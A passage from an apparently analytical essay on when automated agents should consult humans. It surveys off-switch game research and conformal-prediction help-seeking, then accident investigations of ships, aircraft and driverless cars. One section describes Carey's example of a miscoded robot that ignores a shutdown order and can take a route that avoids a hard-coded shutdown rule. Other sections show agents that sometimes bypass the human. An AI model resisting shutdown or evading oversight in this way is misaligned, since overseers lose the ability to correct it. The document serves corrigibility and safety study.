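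The paper calls the difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without outside information can't tell which is which. Some earlier work avoids the problem by judging an agent only against what it can still achieve, so an agent in Hell counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues say this is true of the reward guarantees in Cohen and Hutter's 2020 work on agents with mentors. That work also relies on Bayesian inference, which is often computationally infeasible and requires a prior that includes the true environment.

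The new result compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. The average shortfall per step goes to zero, and so does the query rate. The proof splits the shortfall into a part due to worse actions and a part due to ending up in worse situations. It then shows that the total shortfall over T steps is at most T + 1 times the regret in the safety problem, summed over steps. So if the summed safety regret goes to zero, the average reward shortfall does too.

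The rates are slow, however. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on queries over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is 10% of steps for n = 2 and 53% for n = 10. For n = 10, it would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though they expect that starting with existing data could improve the rates considerably.

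### Whether an agent has a reason to ask

These agents ask because their algorithm requires it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead examines when an agent that pursues a goal would benefit from asking. In the game, a robot's objective is to maximise a human's utility, but it is uncertain what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off (utility 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the robot off.

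If the human is rational and approves exactly those actions that are good for them, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human will reject the action if it is bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes its value to her is between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the average value in those cases is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

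But Alice's answer may be misleading if she misspeaks or doesn't know what she wants. The table shows how often this can happen before asking stops being worthwhile for Rob. In the third row, Rob is sure the hotel won't be bad for her.

| Rob's belief about the value | Book at once | Ask first | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
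| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The more confident Rob is, the less it gains by asking and the more reliable Alice has to be. Asking must also have no downside of its own. In the second row, Rob would book without Alice if asking inconvenienced her by more than 0.5.

All these figures come from Rob's beliefs. Even if Alice would hate the hotel, Rob has no reason to ask her if he holds the belief in the third row, and the theorem remains true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also accept that ignoring the human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

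Neth objects that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the agent defers depends on its prior beliefs about their preferences, and those beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. The objection seems right to the extent that the game was meant to guarantee deference. The game still gives a good reason to build agents that are uncertain about what people want.

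### What the human knows

The robot's incentive also depends on whether the human is well informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer (−5), while 1.0 code fails harmlessly on version 2.0 (−1).

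If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could approve only matching code, and the average would be 2.

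Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Between that case and the opposite extreme, giving the human a little more information can make an optimal agent defer less. If a referral leaves out what the agent has seen, the human therefore has less to contribute, and an agent of this kind has less reason to refer.

### When the agent's model is wrong

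*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a programming error in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. The robot can take a risky action, worth either 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, or a safe one worth 1. Its reward function has a 10% chance of having the wrong sign in one place, which would make it calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, even when told to shut down. It is uncertain about the human's preferences, as the theory recommends, but not about the part of its reward function that is wrong.

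A 5% chance of losing 50 makes the expected value of the game negative whatever the human does. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9. The rule works because it doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the states where the rule applies, the expected value is negative again.

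A model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to obey. When its model lacked features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm.

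They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks how often its model can account for each order taken individually. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. This works because the orders arrive whether or not the robot thinks it needs them. An agent that hears from people only when it decides to ask would collect much less of this evidence.

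### A bounded error rate for robots that ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee without assuming that the model is accurate or calibrated. Suppose a robot has to choose among several actions, and its designers have 99 past tasks for which they know the right action. For each task they record a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right action. They set the threshold at the 90th smallest score. On a new task, the robot keeps every action whose score is at or below the threshold.

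If the new task is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its correct option is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The correct option therefore has at least a 90% chance of being kept.

KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that plan with a language model, uses such a set to decide when to ask for help. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. Told to fetch "the cup", the robot would ask which one if the model gave the blue cup 0.55 and the red cup 0.35, but not if the model gave the blue cup 0.93. The robot acts wrongly without asking only when the single remaining option is wrong, so at the 90% setting it does so on at most 10% of tasks.

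This guarantee limits silent misses as a share of all tasks, not as a share of the tasks that needed help. If the model's first choice is right 90% of the time, a robot that never asks already satisfies it, even though its recall is zero. An operator who wants few silent misses has to choose a stricter setting, such as 99%, and accept more questions.

Some conformal guarantees limit false alarms but not missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a failure detector for two-armed robots that sets its threshold using only normal runs. This limits the share of normal runs that raise a false alarm, but a failure that scores like a normal run can still go unnoticed.

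### Why the order of cases must not matter

The argument about the 100 places requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. Successive steps of one task are usually not exchangeable, because each action affects what comes next. The failure detector therefore treats a whole run as one case and uses its highest smoothed score. But worn hardware or a drifting sensor can still make later runs differ from earlier ones.

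*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that a change in the mix of cases alone can break the guarantee. Suppose 90% of the calibration tasks are easy and 10% are hard, and the robot's set leaves out the right option on 5% of the easy tasks and 55% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 10%, which meets the guarantee. If half the tasks in use are hard, the overall rate rises to 30%.

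One remedy is to weight the calibration cases to match the new mix, which in this example means counting each hard task nine times as much as an easy one. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), this restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and right answers hasn't changed. For gradual drift, one can give recent cases more weight. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) use new cases without known answers to estimate how much of the guarantee is lost.

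*Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) describes the trade-off between these approaches. Methods that don't use the right answers have to assume the shift is easy enough that they can work out its effects from the old data. Online methods, which keep adjusting the threshold as answers come in, can handle arbitrary shifts. But a robot that acts without asking usually doesn't get the right answer afterwards, and if it has caused irreparable harm, adjusting the threshold comes too late.

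## Accident reports from ships and aircraft

The proofs about agents that ask for help assume that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar, but accident investigators have documented machines that couldn't. An autopilot's equivalent of a coding agent's referral is to sound an alarm, or to disconnect and hand control to the crew. Either response is triggered by what the sensors and software indicate about the world. In three accidents, investigators reconstructed the sequence from sensor to response in enough detail to find where it failed.

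### Royal Majesty: two positions from one source

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to the east. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1997) traces the ship's navigation error to its GPS antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had separated from the antenna enough that the receiver lost its satellite data. The receiver then automatically switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea pushing the ship west-southwest.

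The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small display, marked its data as invalid, and closed an electronic switch that could have set off an external alarm. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console, and the installer had never connected an external alarm.

The autopilot ignored the marks showing that the position data was invalid. Its maker, STN Atlas, expected any device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send satellite positions, or blanks or a frozen position if it had none. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to identify itself as GPS in both modes because the industry's data standard had no system-mode code for dead reckoning. Raytheon assumed the listening device would check the validity marks.

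The autopilot also had a cross-check. It continuously calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This was a sensible trigger as long as one of the positions came from satellites. After the switch, both came from the same compass and speed log, so they contained the same error and the difference stayed close to zero. The crew could have set the limit as low as 10 metres, and the alarm still would not have sounded.

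The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which provided an independent position the whole time using radio stations on land, but the autopilot accepted only one position source at a time and could not compare Loran-C with GPS. The ship drifted seventeen miles in about 33 hours, an average of half a knot. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected the two positions to differ by up to a mile. Even an alarm set to sound at a difference of two miles would have gone off after about four hours at that rate, more than a day before the grounding.

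### What the officers could see

The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot was not an independent check. It agreed with the autopilot's map for the same reason that the alarm stayed silent. The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which must by then have been more than ten miles off track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

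At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the shipping lanes. Glare kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy. Company rules required him to call the master if he failed to sight a navigation mark on time. Instead he told the master he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

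This rule set a fixed trigger for a human subordinate, requiring the officer to call regardless of what he thought of the situation. Instead, he decided whether the rule mattered using his own assessment, which he had taken from the faulty system. Lookouts also reported a yellow light, several high red lights and, shortly before the grounding, blue and white water dead ahead, but the officer only acknowledged the reports and took no action.

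The depth sounder's alarm could have alerted the crew despite the position error, because the sounder measures the water under the keel without using the ship's position. The crew normally set the alarm to 3 metres at sea, but it was still at 0, the setting they used in harbour to stop it from going off constantly. The NTSB estimates that the normal setting might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

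Interference had often made the GPS position jump, and the jumps usually set off the position alarm, so the officers had come to trust it to warn them of bad GPS data. The NTSB cites a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry, who called this a *primary/backup inversion*, in which people stop watching the main indicator and rely on the alarm that was meant to back it up. The same interference had also put "SOL" and "DR" on the display many times, for a few minutes each time, so the officers may have learned to ignore the letters.

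In this case, a logging device against the rear wall of the bridge recorded the failure. It took its course and speed from the GPS receiver and printed alternating courses of 197° and 000° all the way to Boston, while the ship was steering about 336°. The log helped the investigators, but nothing had prompted anyone to read it during the voyage.

The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare several independent position receivers and tell the crew when they disagree. It asked for alarms that continue until somebody silences them, an explicit code for dead reckoning in the data standard, and formal training for officers. It also wanted manufacturers to analyse how each component could fail and how the others would respond, during design and again after installation if the equipment had changed. Each company's design made some sense by itself, but the fault was in what each assumed about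 the other, so testing the autopilot or the receiver alone could easily have missed it.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: landing mode in the air

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed while approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. Nine people died and 120 were injured. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had displayed −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust automatically, reduced thrust as if the aircraft were in the final phase of landing.

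The aircraft was at about 2,000 feet when this happened, according to a summary of the Board's report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport*. Closing the throttles is correct just above a runway, so the autothrottle responded correctly to the height it had received. Its data showed nothing wrong that would call for handing over to the pilots. No threshold in the autothrottle would have changed that, because a reading of −8 feet doesn't look like a borderline case.

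There were two radio altimeters on board, and the faulty one fed the autothrottle. As on the Royal Majesty, then, a second measurement existed that might have exposed the first. (Boeing later added a comparison between two sensors of another kind when it redesigned the 737 MAX's flight-control software.)

The pilots had better information than the autothrottle, because they could see in the cockpit both that the altimeter had failed and that the airspeed was falling. Lacagnina (2010), summarising the investigation for the Flight Safety Foundation, writes that they did not heed the loss of speed until the stick shaker activated. This device vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. It worked despite the false height reading, but not until the aircraft was just below 500 feet. The pilots' reactions were uncoordinated,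 and they applied full thrust too late to recover. The aircraft hit the ground 1.5 km from the runway.

The stick shaker shows the limits of an independent alarm. It went off because it did not share the autothrottle's error, but it activates only when a stall is close, and by then the aircraft had descended about 1,500 feet. An alarm for the disagreement between the altimeters could have sounded when the problem began.

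Lacagnina quotes the Board's conclusion that the accident came from "a convergence of circumstances", with air traffic control among them. According to a summary of Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation into accident of TK1951* (2009), the crew should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because the approach was already unstable. That rule would have worked without anyone diagnosing the altimeter. The investigators made recommendations on aircraft operation, airworthiness and air traffic management, according to *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, an entry on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary.

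### Air France 447: a warning that stopped in a deep stall

The third accident began with a handover that worked as designed. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected inconsistent airspeed readings, and the autopilot disconnected. In AI terms, the trigger fired and a person received the case. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

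*Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigators, describes how little information the pilots received when the autopilot handed over control. The cockpit message screen listed the consequences of the fault, such as the disconnected autopilot, but no message identified the cause, although several systems had detected it. The captain was on his rest break, so the two copilots had to work out the cause while flying by hand at an altitude where neither had trained to do so.

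The pilots also lost a protection they needed when they took over. The flight controls switched to a backup mode called alternate law. This mode has a stall warning but lacks the protection of normal law, which keeps an A330 from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and crew | Stall warning |
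|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the pilot flying pulls the nose up | Sounds briefly, twice |
| 2:10:51 | The pilots apply full thrust, with the nose still up | Starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:45 | The angle of attack exceeds 40° and all recorded speeds become invalid | Stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down and the speeds become valid again | Returns |
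| 2:14:28 | The recordings end, with the aircraft descending at 10,912 feet per minute | |

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a stall begins when it gets too large. The A330 measures it with sensors that need enough airflow to be reliable. To prevent false warnings, the designers added a rule that if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning can't sound. The aircraft had been cruising at about 275 knots, so it's easy to see why nobody expected the rule to matter in the air.

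But in a deep enough stall, the measured speed can fall below 60 knots. The system then treated strong evidence of a stall as a lack of evidence, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots and the warning came back. According to the BEA, he reacted at least twice by pulling the nose up again, which stopped the warning.

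### How much the silence mattered

The evidence doesn't support treating the 60-knot rule as the explanation of the crash. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it, and for much of that time they had usable speeds. About fifteen seconds after it started, the cockpit displays showed the same speed, 185 knots. The BEA thinks it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned and heard the warning stop and start. Its list of factors behind the crew's failure to respond does not include the rule.

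The rule was meant to keep the alarm credible, but it may have done more harm at the beginning, by making the crew trust the alarm less. The BEA notes that the first warnings should have lasted several seconds and attributes their shortness to the drop in measured speeds, some of which briefly fell below 60 knots. It lists those short warnings among the reasons the crew may have dismissed the later one as false.

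The copilots could see their altitude, pitch and rate of descent, and could feel the shaking that comes with a stall. The pilot flying may have taken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed, which pilots learn to fear. No cockpit instrument displayed the angle of attack. The *flight director*, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and for part of the stall it directed him to raise the nose. The BEA suggests that the return of the bars made them look trustworthy, since they disappear when their data are bad and their reappearance therefore seems to mean that the data are good.

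The BEA issued 41 recommendations. It asked regulators to review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, to consider showing pilots the angle of attack directly, and to study a dedicated message for when the computers detect a fault of this kind. It also wanted pilots to practise manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, and to train with real surprises, because crews at the time knew the simulator scripts in advance.

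The BEA's broadest criticism was of the assumption behind the handover. The safety case for a loss of airspeed relied on the crew to keep control, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. According to the BEA, a crew that no longer understands the situation loses all three abilities at once. Even a system that consults a human in every case that needs one doesn't help much if the fault that prompts the consultation also leaves that person unable to deal with it.

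### Misreading the mode and misreading the world

The NTSB gives an example of a mode error from 1992, when an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountainside on its approach to Strasbourg. The French investigation determined that the pilots had confused two display modes that looked almost identical, and had entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 150 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended nearly four times as fast as the pilots intended.

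In the Strasbourg case the pilots chose the setting themselves. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation, described a harder problem in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Unlike a simple device, which changes mode only when its user changes it, cockpit automation can also change mode because a sensor reading crosses a limit or because of an instruction entered much earlier. Pilots then have to notice a change they did not command. Sarter and Woods argued that this produces errors of omission, in which the pilot fails to step in because nothing appears to call for it. Older mode errors were mostly wrong actions, which give the person something to notice.

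All three accidents involved mode changes that nobody commanded: the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, the autothrottle to landing mode, and the A330 to alternate law. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have fully understood the switch to alternate law and may have still believed that the aircraft could not stall.

A crew misreading the mode and a machine acting on false data are different problems and need different remedies. At Strasbourg the flight computers had accurate data and carried out the instruction they received, and a clearer display would probably have prevented the accident. At Amsterdam a clear display could have shown the pilots that the autothrottle was in its landing mode, but the system needed a second measurement of height to detect that the aircraft was still in the air.

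On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver and the autopilot had different problems. The receiver registered its own mode correctly but displayed it in much smaller characters than the position. The autopilot had not detected that the source of its data had changed, so its console could not have warned the officers, however well designed it was. A better display would have addressed only the receiver's problem.

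Investigators of both the ship and the A330 also wanted people to be involved in the mode change. The NTSB criticised the GPS receiver for switching modes without requiring anyone to acknowledge that the new mode was acceptable. The BEA asked regulators to review when the flight director should need a pilot's action before it comes back. Both ideas amount to a fixed trigger on a change of mode. The machine doesn't have to assess whether the change is dangerous, but some component does have to detect the change, as the ship's GPS receiver did and its autopilot did not.

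### What an accident report can establish

These investigations provide strong evidence of how the accidents happened. After the grounding, investigators tested the Royal Majesty's receiver and confirmed that it sent dead-reckoned positions to the autopilot when the antenna was disconnected. The BEA had about 1,300 recorded parameters from the A330 and could compare them with a simulation of the aircraft. Such tests and recordings are much better evidence than the PocketOS agent's account of its own reasoning.

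The evidence about what people were thinking is weaker. Recorders capture what pilots said and did, and the BEA uses "likely" and "possible" when it describes their thoughts. Claims about what would have prevented an accident are also uncertain. The depth alarm on the Royal Majesty would have sounded if the crew had set it to 3 metres, but the second officer might not have acted on it, given how he treated the lookouts' reports.

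Accident reports can't show how often a trigger fails. Investigators write them because something went badly wrong, so they record a trigger's failures and almost none of its successes. Suppose a rule like the A330's suppresses 999 false stall warnings and one real one, while another rule suppresses nine false warnings and one real one. The accident reports for the two rules could be identical. But removing the first rule would add 999 false alarms for each real stall it uncovered, and both accidents with suppressed alarms show that crews learn to disregard signals that have often meant nothing. The BEA recommended a review of the 60-knot rule, which is about the most that one accident can justify.

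The same applies to accidents that automation prevented. The A330's normal law stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft, but investigators don't write long reports about flights that didn't stall. Similarly, a GPS receiver that falls back to dead reckoning for two minutes keeps a usable position on the screen, and on most voyages presumably nothing more happens. The NTSB's report doesn't count those voyages, so it can't show whether the fallback made ships safer overall. It shows only that this version could fail without anyone noticing.

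Investigators can learn something from similar events that ended well. The BEA compared the accident with seventeen similar events to judge whether another crew would probably have responded as this one did. The crews in those events rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Failing to follow the procedure was therefore common, and it hadn't caused more concern because it usually did no harm. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths.

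The seventeen events also cannot serve as a denominator, because they include only those that somebody reported or found. The BEA says that crews' reports often fail to show how serious an event was, and that in some cases only later analysis of the recorded data did. Inspectors directly observed even fewer ordinary flights. French inspectors carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which flew about 350,000 flights, and the crews knew what the inspectors expected. To estimate how often a trigger fails, one needs records of ordinary operation as well as of accidents, and regulators have begun to require some of these records for driverless cars.

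## Crash investigations and operating records of driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States report their crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and some also publish how far their cars drive. The mileage figures help turn crash counts into crash rates. But these records don't show how often a car should have consulted a person, and the best evidence on that still comes from a few cases that investigators or companies have described in detail. In Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, a car did not get a person's help in time. In San Francisco in 2025, many cars requested help at the same time and the staff fell behind. In Austin in 2026, a car requested help and a person gave it the wrong answer.

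### Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software labelled each object a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that label. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so it predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

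| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
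| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that path. Each time it changed her label, it was left with no record of her movement, and when a label lasted long enough to build one, it assumed she was travelling along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

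At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. Stopping from 43 mph at that rate takes about 27 metres, but she was about 22 metres away. The software then began what Uber called *action suppression*, a one-second pause in which it held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

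The software gave no alert during the pause. The car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres before the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

An alert therefore required the software to predict a collision and then wait a second. The changing labels were a much earlier sign that the software could not identify the object. They began more than five seconds before impact but did not trigger anything. About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, so an alert at the first change of label might have given her enough time. But an alert at every change of label would probably go off so often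 that operators would start to ignore it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to address people's known tendency to stop watching automation that usually works.

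Uber had also removed an independent check by having the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking shut off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies expected their radars to interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking alone would have prevented 17 of the 20 collisions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the maker of the system, so the real figures would probably be somewhat worse. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's systems on, stopped discarding an object's earlier positions and allowed its own software to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

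### San Francisco, 2023: moving before anyone could look

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was travelling through San Francisco with nobody inside, unlike the Uber car, which had a person on board. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

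Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next few seconds from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and at 1.83 seconds the car set off again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. At 5.8 seconds the software detected wheel slip, caused by her legs, and it stopped the car three seconds later. It still had not recognised that a person was underneath. Without the wheel slip, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

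Cruise had staff in Arizona who could advise its cars. According to Fortune (2024), they were hourly workers at desks with three screens each. The car sent them a three-second video of the collision within seconds, and they had live video and sound within five seconds of impact. By then the car was already pulling over. It had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before setting off, too short a time for any person to respond.

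The car contacted people promptly, but its next move did not depend on what they said. Koopman treats this as a failure to ask for help in time, and argues that the car should have needed a remote worker's permission to move at all. Cruise (2023) explains in its recall notice that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on details such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The collision had made the car's assessment of these details unreliable, because the woman was too close to the car for its roof-level view to be much use.

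The software, however, correctly detected a collision and misjudged only its type. A fixed rule that kept the car still after any collision until a person had looked would have relied only on that correct detection, but it would also make cars block the road after trivial bumps. Koopman suspects that criticism of Cruise for earlier stranded cars influenced the design, though he has no direct evidence.

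One of his two sources, Exponent's report, is heavily redacted, and he recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the best possible light. Even so, Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the system apparently worked as its engineers had built it.

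The remote staff who were consulted did not get the information to those who needed it, either. They saw the woman on the bonnet and the car pulling over. But a 14-second video that the car sent them three minutes later left out the dragging, and Cruise's response team in San Francisco first classed the crash as minor. The team did not clearly mention the dragging in its messages until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

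Other companies still let a car move after a collision without a person's approval. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a remote worker has confirmed it. They evidently don't always do so at once. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

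### How remote assistance works

In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, but the car still does the driving. A Waymo car might send a worker a question, such as whether a road is closed. The worker might answer or draw a path around an obstacle, and the car then decides whether to use the response.

A driverless car decides whether to ask a remote worker for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's remote workers do not continuously monitor any vehicle and respond only to requests that the car initiates. Tesla's workers can't connect to a car at will either. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says that its staff monitor the fleet but are not involved in a car's decisions until it asks for help. So if a Waymo car misreads a scene and doesn't ask for help, no remote worker is watching who might notice the mistake.

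Waymo has tried to make its cars request help readily. According to its letter to Markey, a car may ask for more context "even if the [automated driving system] can confidently proceed." This should catch some cases in which the car is slightly too confident. It won't help if the car detects no ambiguity in the scene, as happened when the Cruise car classified its collision as a side impact.

A request for human help does not necessarily stop the car. Waymo says that workers answer within seconds on average, that the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone replies. In those cases the worker does not affect what the car does, although the log contains a request. A high number of requests is therefore weak evidence of human oversight unless one also knows how many made the car wait.

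### December 2025: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at its peak. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also asked a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a sharp rise in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and sent its cars back to their depots in waves. It has not published how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how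 many got stuck.

A backlog of requests can build up quickly even when a service normally has twice the staff it needs. Suppose 70 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. On a normal day 70 requests arrive each minute, and half the workers are free. If the number triples to 210, the queue grows by 70 a minute. After ten minutes 700 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker.

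Driverless cars normally ask for human help for largely unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out over the day. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to ask, so their requests arrived together, though each may have been reasonable on its own.

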